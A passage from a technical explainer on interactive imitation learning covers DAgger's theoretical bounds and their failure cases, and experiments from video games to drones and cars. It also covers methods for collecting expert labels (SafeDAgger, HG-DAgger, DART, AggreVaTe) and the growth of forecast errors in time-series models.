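These penalties are pessimistic because the distance bound assumes that a single expert decision can make all the states in a run unlike the learner's own. The bound also leaves out any benefit from the more useful states that the expert's help may lead to.

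Both the regret and the penalty shrink roughly as $1/N$. If $N$ is of order $T$, up to logarithmic factors, some policy in the sequence has a loss of at most $\varepsilon_N+O(1/T)$ on its own states. Combining this with recoverability, and taking $N$ of order $uT$, gives

$$J(\hat\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+uT\varepsilon_N+O(1).$$

For a minute of ALVINN's driving, with $T=1{,}500$ and $u$ about 50, $uT$ is 75,000. That is a lot of retraining, but far less than the 33 million iterations required by SMILe's worst-case settings. The proof bounds the average over the sequence of policies, so the guarantee also holds in expectation for a single policy drawn at random from the sequence and kept in control for all $T$ steps. SMILe instead redraws its policy at every step.

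### With a finite number of rollouts

So far we have assumed that the true loss on the current policy's states is known at each iteration, which would take infinitely many rollouts. Suppose instead that each iteration has $m$ rollouts. The data are not independent, because the policy in iteration 5 depends on iterations 1 to 4. But $\hat\pi_5$ has not trained on the new rollouts in iteration 5, so the difference between its true loss and its loss on each of them has mean zero, given everything that came before.

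A running sum of such differences is a martingale, and the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality limits how far it can stray from zero. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the cost of having finite data is one more term:

$$\ell_{\max}\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{mN}}.$$

The training loss of the best policy on the sampled rollouts, $\hat\varepsilon_N$, also replaces the true hindsight loss $\varepsilon_N$. One can compute $\hat\varepsilon_N$ after the run. For behaviour cloning, a low training loss gives only the quadratic bound.

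At 95% confidence and with $\ell_{\max}=1$, the extra term is 0.1 after about 600 rollouts in total and 0.01 after about 60,000. Shrinking the term to $1/T$ requires a number of rollouts that grows with $T^2$. Ross and colleagues suggest that a finer analysis, using strong convexity again, might reduce this to about $T\ln(T/\delta)$, or roughly 760 rollouts for $T=100$, ignoring constants.

### When no policy fits the data

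Low regret does not guarantee a good policy if $\varepsilon_N$ is large. The pooled dataset contains the states visited by every policy so far, including the poor early ones, and a single policy has to match the expert on all of these states. A linear steering rule might fit images from centred driving or images from a van drifting left, but not both. Ross and colleagues assume that for any distribution of states, some policy in the class has a small loss. This assumption fails in the button game, where the learner sees only the picture and its own last press.

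Li and Zhang (2023) point out in *Agnostic Interactive Imitation Learning* that no one can know $\varepsilon_N$ in advance, because it depends on the states that a particular run visits. They also show, with an example they credit to a reviewer, that a no-regret learner can settle on the worse of two policies. An expert skier takes a fast route without error, at a cost of 0. The learner has only two policies. One takes an easy slope at the start and incurs a total cost of 1. The other follows the expert onto the fast route, makes the wrong move at the second step and incurs the maximum cost at every step from then on, for a total of 99 over 100 steps.

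The two policies differ only at the top of the hill, where the second agrees with the expert and the first doesn't. So the second has the lower imitation loss on every possible dataset, and any no-regret learner ends up choosing it almost always. The guarantee allows this. The second policy disagrees with the expert at one step in 100 and cannot recover from that mistake, so $u=99$ and $uT\varepsilon_N = 99\times100\times0.01=99$. But the guarantee is relative to the expert, and a learner that cannot match the expert may do better with a policy that imitates it less closely.

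*When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) describes DAgger as very popular in practice, but cites a 2025 analysis in which errors can compound again when the policy class doesn't contain the expert.

### When the loss counts mistakes

A linear policy can be trained with a strongly convex loss, such as squared error with a suitable penalty on large weights. A loss that counts mistakes is not convex, and the losses of policies such as decision trees and neural networks are generally not convex in their parameters. Li and Zhang (2022), in *On Efficient Online Imitation Learning via Classification*, proved that for any horizon of at least 3, there is a task and a class of policies for which no learner that picks one policy from the class in each round can make its regret shrink when the loss counts mistakes. This holds even if the learner picks at random.

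This can happen at a road junction. Policy A turns left and policy B turns right, and the van then stays on that road whatever it does. The expert would turn left, but its actions match B's on the left road and A's on the right road. Over 100 steps, A errs at every step except the junction when it drives, and B errs at all 100 when it drives. The learner's average loss is therefore at least 0.99 whichever policy it picks. But on any pooled dataset, the losses of A and B add up to exactly 1, so the better of the two has a loss of at most 0.5. In the usual online setting, a learner can protect itself by choosing at random, because the opponent must fix the loss before the draw, but here the loss depends on which policy is drawn.

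Li and Zhang fix this by drawing a new policy at every step rather than once per run. At the junction, an even mixture of A and B has an average loss of 0.5. On the states the mixture visits, A alone would have a loss of 0.495 and B alone 0.505, so the regret is only 0.005. In general, drawing at every step makes the loss linear in the mixture's weights, so standard online methods achieve regret that shrinks as $1/\sqrt N$. It also brings back the random switching that Ross and colleagues disliked in SMILe.

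The more common solution is to train on a convex loss instead of the number of mistakes. This makes little difference if some policy matches the expert perfectly, but otherwise the policy with the lowest convex loss can be very different from the one that makes the fewest mistakes.

In their 2023 paper, Li and Zhang tested a practical form of randomisation on four simulated robots that learn to walk or run. Their Bootstrap-DAgger trains several policies in each round, each on a random resample of the pooled data, and uses all of them together to collect the next states. With 50 new labels a round, five policies did better than plain DAgger in every case except one, where the two tied, but took about twice as long to run. On two of the robots, ordinary training on the ensemble's data worked about as well as the full method, while averaging several policies trained on DAgger's data brought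 no gain. So the improvement came from the ensemble collecting more useful states than DAgger did.

### Does the last policy work?

The guarantee covers the best policy in the sequence, so using it requires identifying that policy. Testing every policy requires either many rollouts in each iteration or a separate large dataset at the end. The selection also adds a statistical error of order $1/m$, which more iterations do not reduce. Many people return the last policy instead, which is reasonable because it has trained on the most data, and they report good results.

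In *Convergence of Value Aggregation for Imitation Learning*, Ching-An Cheng and Byron Boots gave a two-step example in which this fails badly. States and actions are numbers, and the first state is 0. The second state is $\theta$ times the first action. The only cost is the squared difference between the second action and the second state. The expert always plays the value of the current state, so its cost is zero. The learner has to play the same number $x$ at both steps, and $x=0$ also gives zero cost.

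Suppose $\theta=10$ and the learner starts with $x_1=1$, which stands in for a small numerical error. The second state is then 10, and the expert's answer there is 10, so the learner moves to $x_2=10$. This leads to state 100, where the expert's answer is 100. The average of the two answers is 55, so $x_3=55$. The next state is 550, and the average of 10, 100 and 550 gives $x_4=220$. The cost, $81x^2$, rises from 81 to 3.9 million in three updates, although the class contains a perfect policy. Choosing the best of these four policies by validation would return $x_1$.

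This example uses AggreVaTe, which Ross and Bagnell proposed in 2014. It works like DAgger but assigns each action the cost that would result if the expert took over afterwards, so the first action has zero cost. If the learner instead minimises squared disagreement with the expert, the expert's action of 0 at the first step also enters the objective. The sequence becomes 1, 5, 15, 35, which grows more slowly but still diverges.

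Cheng and Boots showed that, for strongly convex losses, whether the policies converge depends on a stability constant, also written $\theta$. This constant is the rate at which the gradient of the loss changes with the state-generating policy, divided by the curvature $\alpha$. If $\theta<1$, the policies converge, and the last policy's loss approaches the best loss achievable on the states of a single policy, with a gap that shrinks as $N^{2(\theta-1)}$. For $\theta=0.5$, the gap shrinks as $1/N$. For $\theta=0.9$, shrinking it tenfold takes 100,000 times as many iterations. If $\theta>1$, the sequence can diverge, as in the example. *Dynamic Regret Convergence Analysis and an Adaptive Regularization Algorithm* (2018) restates the convergent case in terms of dynamic regret, which compares each policy with the best one for that round's states rather than with one fixed policy for all rounds.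 For $\theta<1$, DAgger's average dynamic regret also tends to zero.

Cheng and Boots considered two ways of stabilising the sequence of policies. The first permanently leaves a share $q$ of the decisions to the expert. This guarantees stability if $q>(1-1/\theta)^{1/T}$, but for $\theta=2$ and $T=100$ the expert would have to make 99.3% of the decisions, so it seems of little use for long tasks. The second gives a fixed extra weight to the loss on the expert's own states, so that its share of the objective does not fall towards zero as the dataset grows. With a weight $\lambda>\theta-1$ the last policy converges, but the loss increases by a factor of about $1+\lambda$. A team running DAgger can do this by reweighting the expert's demonstrations at each retraining.

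### Three experiments

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on two video games and a handwriting task. In the first game, Super Tux Kart, the policy steered a kart at fixed speed around Star Track, a course that floats in space. A kart that fell off went back to the centre of the track, and the researchers counted falls per lap. The policy updated the steering five times a second, using a linear function of a 25 by 19 pixel version of the screen. It was fitted by ridge regression (squared error with a penalty on large weights), so the loss was strongly convex, as the theory requires. A person supplied the correct joystick position for each image. Each of the 20 iterations added one lap, or about 1,000 examples.

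DAgger's policy almost never fell off the track after 5 iterations, and never did after 15. SMILe's final policy still fell off about twice a lap, which Ross and colleagues attributed partly to bad random choices of action. Behaviour cloning did not improve with more data, because the person drove nearly the same lap every time, so an extra lap added another thousand images from the middle of the track and hardly any from its edge.

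The result is much better than the theorem guarantees. With 20 iterations and the expert driving only in the first, the mixing penalty alone is 0.1. Over a lap of 1,000 steps, that allows an extra cost of 100 steps even if $u=1$. The policy also trained and raced on the same track, so the experiment tests recovery from mistakes, not driving on unfamiliar roads.

In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program with access to the game's internal state. The learner used four linear classifiers, one each for left, right, jump and speed, with 27,152 binary features of the screen and recent play as input. Each of the 20 iterations added 5,000 examples. Performance was measured by the average distance Mario travelled on randomly generated stages of about 4,200 to 4,300 units, with a limit of 60 seconds.

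| DAgger schedule | Average distance after 20 iterations |
|---|---|
| $\beta_i=0.5^{i-1}$ | 3030 |
| Expert in the first iteration only | 2980 |

The policies covered about 70% of a stage. DAgger beat SMILe, and it beat SEARN at every one of ten step sizes. With $\beta_i=0.9^{i-1}$ it learned much more slowly and was still improving at the end, as expected if the expert's control keeps the learner from seeing its own mistakes. A decay rate of 0.5 did slightly better than no mixing, but it was the best of nine rates, so the difference may be partly luck. Ross and colleagues suggest a plausible reason for the difference. Early policies often got Mario stuck in one place, which filled the dataset with nearly identical states, and an occasional decision by the expert freed him to collect more varied ones.

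Cloning also stopped improving with more data because Mario got stuck at obstacles. The planner always jumped from some distance away, so its data contained no states in which Mario stood right against an obstacle. When the cloned policy reached an obstacle without having jumped, it had no example of what to do next. More stages from the planner would only have added more jumps from a distance. With DAgger, when Mario got stuck in one iteration, the planner supplied the actions to free him, and the next policy trained on them.

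The handwriting task used about 6,600 words with 52,000 characters, each an image of 8 by 16 pixels. The policy read each word from left to right, and its state included its own guess for the previous letter. A classifier that read each letter separately got 82% of characters right. Adding the previous letter as an input, and using the true letter in training, raised this to 83.6%. DAgger, which trained on the policy's own guesses, reached 85.5%, with about 12% fewer errors than training on true letters.

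SEARN did about as well as DAgger here, even when it replaced the whole policy at each iteration, a setting that was unstable in Mario. This is probably because the policy influences only a small part of its input. The previous letter takes up 26 of the 154 input features, one for each letter, so a wrong guess changes only two features and doesn't affect the next image. In Mario, a wrong jump can change everything on the screen. Distribution shift is milder in a task like this one, so correcting it helps less.

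In the handwriting task, the expert was the transcription, which gives the correct letter regardless of what the policy predicted before it. In Mario, the expert was a program that could answer thousands of queries. Only the kart-racing task needed a human expert, who had to give a joystick position for every image of a lap that the policy was driving.

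## Getting labels from real experts, 2013 to 2026

After the first lap, the person labelling images for the kart held a joystick that no longer steered it. This is only tedious in a video game, but on a real machine it makes the labels worse and leaves a half-trained policy in control of something that can crash.

### A drone in a forest

In *Learning Monocular Reactive UAV Control in Cluttered Natural Environments* (2012, presented at a conference in 2013), Ross, Melik-Barkhudarov and colleagues applied DAgger, which had been used on video games, to a real robot. The robot, a 420-gram quadrotor with one cheap camera, had to fly between trees at a fixed forward speed and height. The policy chose only the sideways velocity, as a linear function of image features fitted by ridge regression.

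The pilot avoided trees early, so the pilot's own flights contained none of the hard turns that the first policy needed when its errors took it close to a tree. In later rounds, the policy flew the drone while the pilot gave the correct commands on a joystick that had no effect on the flight.

The pilot could easily tell whether the drone should go left or right, but not how sharply, because people judge a turn by watching its effect. Without that feedback, the pilot often turned too hard, and a policy's performance can fall quickly once it copies such turns. Ross and colleagues added a line to the video that moved left or right with the joystick and showed roughly where the drone would go if it followed the command.

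The pilot's corrections also lagged behind the images. If the pilot needs 0.3 seconds to react and the drone takes ten commands a second, each correction is paired with an image three frames too late. At 1.5 metres a second, the drone has flown another 45 cm by then. The pilot therefore labelled the flights afterwards, from a recording played at a third of real speed, which would cut the lag to one frame.

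Crashes were harder to deal with because DAgger requires labels in every state the policy reaches, including those just before the drone hits a tree. The pilot could take over or force a landing for safety, so the data lacked many of these states. According to Ross and colleagues, the guarantee still holds as long as it is possible to learn a policy that stays within the region where the pilot lets the drone fly.

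They ran three rounds of DAgger in a park and three in a dense forest, where they used a newer drone with a better camera.

| | Park | Dense forest |
|---|---|---|
| Tree density | 1 per 12 × 12 m | 1 per 3 × 3 m |
| Speed | about 1 m/s | 1.5 m/s |
| Training flights | 1 km | 1.2 km |
| Average distance before a failure | about 50 m | about 40 m |
| The same, not counting branches, leaves and obstacles outside the camera's view | about 120 m | about 120 m |
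| Human pilot, all obstacles | over 220 m without hitting a tree | about 80 m |

In the park, 29.3% of failures came from the camera's narrow view. Typically, the drone turned away from one tree, saw another, turned back and hit the first one sideways. More labels cannot fix this, because the right command depends on a tree that is no longer in the image. In the dense forest, the second policy was slightly worse than the first, and the third was much better. This is consistent with DAgger's guarantee, which covers only the best policy in the sequence. The flights do not isolate the benefit of on-policy labels, because each round also added data and nobody trained a policy on the same amount of ordinary piloting data.

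The final park policy also flew 100 metres without a crash in a new, slightly denser area. But the researchers' follow-up, *Learning Transferable Policies for Monocular Reactive MAV Control* (2016), calls it a major limitation that the approach handles only the small shifts caused by the policy's own actions and does not transfer smoothly to new environments.

A label for a robot arm is a vector of joint commands, not a single number like a sideways velocity. Lemmel, Wendel Garcia and colleagues (2026) point out in *Self-Repairing Recurrent Ensembles for Real-Time Recovery from Distribution Shift* that people specify such vectors poorly through a remote-control interface, and cannot specify them at all at the speed of the control loop.

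### Letting the expert finish the run

In AggreVaTe (short for Aggregate Values to Imitate), the expert's task is simply to take over and drive. Each run goes as follows:

1. Pick a step $t$ at random.
2. Let the current policy drive up to step $t-1$.
3. At step $t$, take a trial action, for example a random one.
4. Let the expert drive the rest of the run, and record the total cost from step $t$ onwards.

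The result is one training example, which gives the expert's cost-to-go for one action in one state. The next policy trains on all the examples so far to choose actions with a low cost-to-go.

Measuring mistakes by cost-to-go gives more weight to those with worse consequences. Suppose a van drives 100 steps along a cliff road. One policy goes over the edge at the first step. Nothing the driver does after that matters, so the driver labels the other 99 steps "straight ahead", and the policy matches the label every time. Its error rate is 1%. A second policy stays out of danger but differs from the driver at five steps, each of which puts the van on the verge for one step. Its error rate is 5%, so a method that counts disagreements ranks the first policy higher. But the first policy's single mistake has a cost-to-go of 100, while the second policy's five mistakes total 5.

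The guarantee that Ross and Bagnell proved in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* reflects this. Leaving out a term for the expert's share of the driving, which shrinks as $1/N$, it is

$$J(\hat\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+T(\varepsilon_{\text{class}}+\gamma_N).$$

Here $\gamma_N$ is the average regret, as for DAgger, but measured in cost-to-go. The term $\varepsilon_{\text{class}}$ is the average extra cost-to-go of the best single policy on the pooled data, compared with taking the best action in each state. The loss already measures how much each mistake adds to the cost-to-go, so this bound doesn't need the factor $u$ from DAgger's bound.

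A 100-step run gives DAgger 100 labels, but it gives AggreVaTe only the cost of one action in one state. Someone also has to measure that cost, which people often use imitation learning to avoid, and trying random actions near a real cliff is dangerous. If the trial actions are uniformly random and the policy comes from a regression on the recorded costs, the main term of the bound becomes $2T\sqrt{|A|\,\varepsilon}$, where $|A|$ is the number of actions and $\varepsilon$ is the regression's excess squared error plus its regret. With ALVINN's 30 steering directions, 100 steps and $\varepsilon=0.0001$, the bound still allows about 11 steps of extra cost.

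AggreVaTe also doesn't help the skier from the previous section. At the top of the hill, the expert's cost-to-go is 0 for the fast route and 1 for the easy slope, so AggreVaTe still chooses the fast route. Ross and Bagnell describe the same problem on a short, narrow road between cliffs that only the expert can drive. The expert's cost-to-go underestimates the learner's cost when the learner cannot do what the expert does next.

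### AggreVaTeD

Retraining a large neural network on all past data in every round takes more and more computation. Sun, Venkatraman and colleagues (2017), in *Deeply AggreVaTeD*, replaced the retraining with one gradient step per round, using only the newest runs. For a choice between discrete actions, the gradient is

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}E_{s\sim d^t_{\pi}}\Big[\sum_a \nabla\pi(a\mid s)\,Q^*_{T-t+1}(s,a)\Big],$$

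where $\pi(a\mid s)$ is the probability that the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$. A step against this gradient moves probability from actions with a high cost-to-go to actions with a low one. Nobody needs to store earlier runs. The loss is not convex in a neural network's parameters, however, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the 2014 analysis then no longer applies.

A tree of left-or-right choices illustrates the advantage of learning from an expert's cost-to-go over reinforcement learning. Ten choices lead to 1,024 possible ends, and a learner that sees only the final cost has to try many of them. If the expert gives the exact cost-to-go of both branches at each fork, each answer rules out half of the remaining ends, so the learner needs only ten forks.

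The method can also do better than its expert, because taking a different action and then letting the expert take over may work better than the expert's own choice. In simulation, the best policies beat the expert by 25% at balancing a pole on a cart, by 5.8% at swinging up a two-link pendulum and by 5.4% at walking, and reached 97% of the expert's performance at hopping. On a task of parsing handwritten algebra, a recurrent network trained with AggreVaTeD attached 92.4% of symbols correctly, against 81.3% for the same kind of network trained only on the expert's states. DAgger had earlier reached 83.2%, but with a different type of model, so the gap between the two methods is unclear.

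The experts in these experiments were trained networks and, for the algebra, the correct parses, so a cost-to-go was easy to compute. Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Aware Imitation Learning from Model Predictive Control for Autonomous Vehicle Lateral Control*, compute it with a planning program that steers by optimising a short stretch of future driving. They fix the learner's steering angle as the first move, let the program re-optimise the rest, and subtract the cost of the program's own plan from the cost of the result. The difference is exactly how much the learner's action adds to the cost over the planned stretch, and it can be computed without finishing a drive. They let a policy drive to collect data only if it passes a mathematical test of stability.

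### Predicting when the learner will disagree

People tire of labelling every state, and most labels from a competent learner's run just match what it did. Zhang and Cho (2016), in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, proposed SafeDAgger, which adds a second, simpler model called the safety policy. This model uses the learner's internal features to predict whether the learner's steering will differ from the expert's by more than a threshold. If so, the expert takes control, and only those states go into the dataset with the expert's labels.

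In a car-racing simulator, the steering scale ran from −1 to 1 and the threshold on the squared difference was 0.0025, a difference of 0.05. About a fifth of the initial examples exceeded the threshold. The expert was a rule-based driver with access to the simulator's internal state, while the learner saw only camera images. SafeDAgger and DAgger each added 30,000, 30,000 and 10,000 examples over three rounds. DAgger drew its examples at random from up to 390,000 states per round. After the third round, the SafeDAgger policy drove the three test tracks perfectly on its own, while DAgger had improved more slowly. DAgger could draw its random sample before asking for any labels, so the experiment mainly shows that the same number of labels helps more on the difficult states.

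The safety policy was useful even without further training. A learner trained only on the expert's driving completed the test tracks when the safety policy could hand control to the expert. The expert drove 7% of the time on empty roads and 11% in traffic.

Zhang and Cho argue that SafeDAgger keeps much of DAgger's guarantee if one gradually raises the disagreement threshold. Once the threshold exceeds every disagreement, the learner does all the driving, as in DAgger when the expert's share is zero. But the same threshold determines which states get labeled, so none would get a label. Even at lower thresholds, SafeDAgger's loss, unlike DAgger's, leaves out states where the safety policy predicts agreement. If the earlier data doesn't cover those states either, nothing in the training set prevents a later policy from getting worse there. In practice, Zhang and Cho kept the threshold fixed,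 and the expert's share of the driving still fell.

A real driver would also need warning before a handover. In another run, the safety policy predicted disagreement one second ahead, and the results were similar.

### Letting the person decide

Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, objected to any scheme in which a program switches control back and forth between the human and the learned policy. If the wheel responds only some of the time, drivers perceive a delay and change how they drive to compensate. Pilots who know they have only partial control tend to overcorrect. Switching between two controllers can also make a vehicle unstable, even when each is stable by itself.

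In HG-DAgger (Human-Gated DAgger), the learner drives until a human expert judges the situation unsafe. The expert then takes over, drives back to safety without interruption and returns control. The dataset contains only the original demonstrations and the expert's actions during takeovers.

Kelly and colleagues tested this on a two-lane road with stationary cars about every 30 metres, which the policy had to weave between. All three methods started from a policy trained on 10,000 expert labels and added up to 2,000 in each of five rounds. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than DAgger or behaviour cloning. The tests on a real car used simulated obstacles:

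| Method | Collisions | Times off the road |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 1 | 6 |
| DAgger | 1 | 1 |
| HG-DAgger | 0 | 0 |

These counts are too small to rank the methods, as Kelly and colleagues say. The DAgger baseline was also at a disadvantage because control switched often between the expert and the learner. The expert's share of decisions started at 85% and was multiplied by 0.85 each round, reaching 44% in the fifth. Because each step used a separate random draw, control changed hands at about a quarter of the steps in the first round and half of them in the fifth. DAgger's learning became unstable in the later rounds, which fits the explanation that a perceived delay spoiled the labels. The comparison did not include the drone pilot's solution of labelling a slowed-down recording, which involves no switching.

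HG-DAgger gives up more of DAgger's guarantee than SafeDAgger does. If a takeover lasts five seconds and the expert gives ten labels a second, only the first of the 50 labels is for a state the learner reached unaided, and by the last one the car may be back where the expert would have been all along. The learner's smaller errors, which don't alarm the expert, get no labels. The DAgger theorem requires a bound on the loss on the learner's own states, and a low training loss therefore doesn't provide one. The method is also unsuitable for tasks where a person cannot recognise danger and react in time.

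Kelly and colleagues also used the moments of takeover to estimate which states were risky for the learner. The learner was an ensemble of networks, and they measured its doubt by the spread of the networks' outputs. They set a threshold at the average doubt over the last quarter of the takeovers. The trained policy had 7.5 collisions per kilometre when started from states above this threshold, compared with 0.6 from states below it.

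### Adding noise to the expert's driving

*DART* (Disturbances for Augmenting Robot Trajectories; Laskey, Lee and colleagues, 2017) never gives the learner control, and instead adds random noise to the expert's commands during the demonstration. The van swerves a little, the driver corrects it, and the dataset records the steering the driver chose, without the noise. The swerve never becomes a label, which removes one of Pomerleau's objections to swerving on purpose.

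The noise should push the van into the states that the learner's mistakes would lead to. *Bayesian Disturbance Injection* (2021) gives the underlying bound. The covariate shift is at most

$$T\sqrt{\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\tau\mid\text{learner})\,\|\,p(\tau\mid\text{noisy expert})\big)},$$

where $p(\tau\mid\cdot)$ is the distribution of whole runs, and KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how different two distributions are, with zero for identical ones. To make it small, one trains a learner on the first demonstrations, measures its average squared disagreement with the expert, and uses this as the variance of the noise in the next batch. DART then rescales the variance to match a guess at the finished policy's total error. If the early learner is off by 2 degrees on average but one expects the final one to be off by 1, the noise gets a standard deviation of 1 degree.

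Laskey and colleagues reported that DART was up to three times faster to compute than DAgger on a simulated humanoid. DART's noise reduced the expert's reward during data collection by only 5%, while the policies that DAgger ran earned 80% less than the expert. When human supervisors taught a real robot to grasp objects from clutter, DART did 62% better than behaviour cloning on average.

DART's data represent the learner's states only as far as the noise resembles the learner's mistakes. A network may steer left whenever it sees a certain shadow, whereas the noise is random at each step. Over 25 steps, independent errors of 1 degree average out to about 0.2 degrees, but a consistent error of 1 degree does not shrink and takes the van much further off course.

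### Calibrated noise after a takeover

Recent robot systems have tried to keep human corrections closer to the learner's own states. In some, the person holds a device that follows the real robot and transmits the forces on it. In others, such as Compliant Residual DAgger, the person adds a correction to the policy's motion without interrupting it. Wang and Kantor (2026), in *Policy-Calibrated DAgger*, argue that with such methods the expert must still do the work of matching the policy's states. They say the same of DART, because the expert has to control a noisy robot and repeat the process for each guess at the final error.

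Wang and Kantor's method collects takeovers as in HG-DAgger and adds the noise afterwards, in software. The learner is a diffusion policy, which generates a sequence of future actions at once by starting from random numbers and removing noise in steps. Wang and Kantor find the shape of the added noise by comparing the policy's predicted sequences with the expert's next movements in the recording. They find its size by running blends of expert and policy in simulation. To make a blend, they add some noise to the expert's action and let the policy remove it, which gives an action between the expert's and the policy's.

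In their model of a blended run, the expert's influence pulls the robot back to the recorded path with strength $K^*$, and the policy's influence pulls it towards some offset $W$ with strength $K$. If the policy has weight $w$, the robot settles where the pulls balance, at a distance

$$x=\frac{wW}{w+\frac{K^*}{K}(1-w)}.$$

When the policy has full control, $w=1$ and $x=W$, but such runs often leave the path entirely. Wang and Kantor therefore find $W$ by measuring $x$ at 13 blends, discarding the runs that diverge, and fitting the curve.

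The program then samples states around the recorded takeover, using noise of this size, and labels each one with actions that lead smoothly back to the recorded path, much as Pomerleau did with his shifted images.

In a simulated task, a three-jointed arm moving in a plane had to reach a goal among obstacles. Behaviour cloning on 500 demonstrations succeeded in 68.0% of trials. The table gives success rates after each round of takeovers. Fixed noise is in units of the median joint movement per step.

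| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 79.9% | 81.9% | 83.3% | 85.3% | 87.3% |
| With fixed noise of 4 | 82.7% | 86.1% | 86.3% | 87.7% | 89.2% |
| With fixed noise of 16 | 83.2% | 85.1% | 83.8% | 83.4% | 84.8% |
| Policy-Calibrated DAgger | 82.0% | 86.2% | 86.5% | 87.5% | 89.3% |

Policy-Calibrated DAgger averaged 2.8 points more than HG-DAgger and about the same as the best fixed noise level. It avoids having to search for that level, which is useful because the best level fell as the policy improved, from 8–16 in the first round to 2–4 by the fourth.

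In a more realistic simulation, a robot arm had to reach a lever in a cluttered engine room using camera images. Two rounds of HG-DAgger left the success rate at about 58%, the same as behaviour cloning. Most failures were collisions within the first second, so few takeovers covered them. The calibrated noise raised the rate to 68.8% in the first round and 63.4% in the second, with standard errors of 4 to 5 points. The added states reused the original camera image, which no longer matched the shifted joints, and this may have limited the gain. In both tasks the expert was a path-planning program that took over by rule, so the experiments do not test the method with human corrections.

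### Pauses that the learner cannot time

Many robot policies predict a sequence of actions and carry out several of them, often for half a second or more, before using a new image. A common explanation for why this helps is that fewer decisions give errors fewer chances to compound. Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) used HG-DAgger to test this explanation in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*. If it is right, correcting the policy in the states it reaches should remove much of the benefit, and policies that use a new image after every action should catch up.

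The main task was to insert and screw in a table leg in simulation. The policies saw the last two frames and predicted 15 actions. Zeng and colleagues trained some policies on a scripted expert whose action depended only on the current and previous states. For other policies, they gave the script human-like habits, such as pauses of hidden length and repeated attempts to line up the leg. Both kinds of policy started with 200 demonstrations. In each of three rounds, the researchers took failed runs, marked the moment when someone should have stepped in, reset the simulator to that point and recorded the expert's correction. Each round added 40 corrections.

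The best number of actions to carry out before looking again fell slightly for the expert without hidden habits and did not noticeably change for the expert with them. The corrections repaired missed insertions and bad screwing, but the policy trained on the expert with hidden habits still repeatedly lined up the leg without inserting it. The frames during a pause look alike, so a policy that sees two frames cannot tell how long it has been waiting. The expert's corrections contained the same pauses. As in the button game, the learner's input lacks information that the expert has.

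The quality of the data mattered far more than the corrections. With human demonstrations, the policy did best when it carried out six actions between observations. With at least 200 demonstrations from the expert that had no hidden habits, it did best when it observed after every action. With only 100, four actions between observations worked best, so compounding errors do seem to matter when data are scarce. The HG-DAgger test covers a single task and uses corrections only from failed runs, so it does not rule out a larger effect from labelling every state.

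Giving the policy a longer memory worked better. With 16 to 20 frames of context and 200 human demonstrations, the best policies took a new observation after one or two actions. With 1,000 demonstrations from the script with hidden habits, long-context policies that took a new observation within three actions succeeded in 93.2% of trials, compared with 90.6% for the best two-frame policy. Context length was also tested on two real two-armed tasks, shaking a single pill out of a bottle and sliding a slip of paper into a tight bag. Increasing it from two frames to eight reduced the best number of actions between observations from eight to two and raised the success rate.

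## Data as Demonstrator: training a predictor on its own rollouts, 2014 to 2015

A pilot, a planner or a trained network can give the right action in a state the learner has reached by mistake. A model that only forecasts has no such expert, just recordings of what a system did. In 2014 and 2015, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University found a way to take corrections from those recordings.

### How forecast errors grow

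The usual way to learn a forecasting model is to cut a recorded sequence $x_0,x_1,\dots,x_T$ into pairs of neighbours $(x_t,x_{t+1})$ and fit a function $\hat f$ that maps each state to the next. Any regression method can do this. To forecast further ahead, one applies $\hat f$ to its own output:

$$\hat x_1=\hat f(x_0),\qquad \hat x_{t+1}=\hat f(\hat x_t).$$

From the second step on, the model faces distribution shift, as a cloned policy does.

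Venkatraman (2017), in the doctoral thesis *Training Strategies for Time Series*, proves a bound on the resulting error under two assumptions. On recorded states, the one-step error $\|\hat f(x_t)-x_{t+1}\|$ is at most $\varepsilon$. And $\hat f$ is Lipschitz continuous with constant $L$, meaning that it turns two inputs a distance $d$ apart into outputs at most $Ld$ apart. Let $e_t=\|\hat x_t-x_t\|$ be the error of the rollout at step $t$. By the triangle inequality,

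$$e_{t+1}\le\|\hat f(\hat x_t)-\hat f(x_t)\|+\|\hat f(x_t)-x_{t+1}\|\le L\,e_t+\varepsilon.$$

The old error passes through the model, which multiplies it by at most $L$, and the model adds a new error of at most $\varepsilon$. The rollout starts from a recorded state, so $e_0=0$, and repeating the inequality $T$ times gives

$$e_T\le\varepsilon\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}L^t.$$

If $L>1$, the sum is $(L^T-1)/(L-1)$, which grows exponentially with $T$. If $L=1$, every term is 1 and the bound is $T\varepsilon$, the same as for $T$ separate errors that simply add up. If $L<1$, the sum never exceeds $1/(1-L)$, so the error stays below $\varepsilon/(1-L)$ however long the rollout. (Venkatraman gives the order in this case as $L\varepsilon$, which is too small. For $L=0.9$ the limit is $10\varepsilon$.) Suppose a model of the van's path is off by at most 1 cm per step on recorded positions:

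| Steps $T$ | $L=0.9$ | $L=1$ | $L=1.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.5 cm | 10 cm | 16 cm |
| 50 | 9.9 cm | 50 cm | 11.6 m |
| 100 | 10 cm | 1 m | 1.4 km |

This exponential growth can occur. Suppose a system's state is a single number that is multiplied by $L>1$ at each step. If a model makes an error of $\varepsilon$ at the first step and applies the exact dynamics from then on, its forecast is off by $L^T\varepsilon$ after $T$ further steps. The bound for behaviour cloning was only quadratic in $T$ because a policy's cost cannot exceed 1 per step, whereas a forecast's error has no such limit.

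A model with $L<1$ is useless for many systems, even though it looks safe. Ribeiro, Tiels and colleagues (2019) point out in *On the smoothness of nonlinear system identification* that such a model has a single resting point, to which all its trajectories converge. Systems that keep oscillating, behave chaotically or are unstable always have $L\ge1$. In Venkatraman's experiments, a model of a burning fire settled into the average of all the frames halfway through its forecast. A good model of a fire or a swinging pendulum therefore needs an $L$ close to 1, and a small estimation error can push $L$ above 1.

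### Fitting the whole rollout

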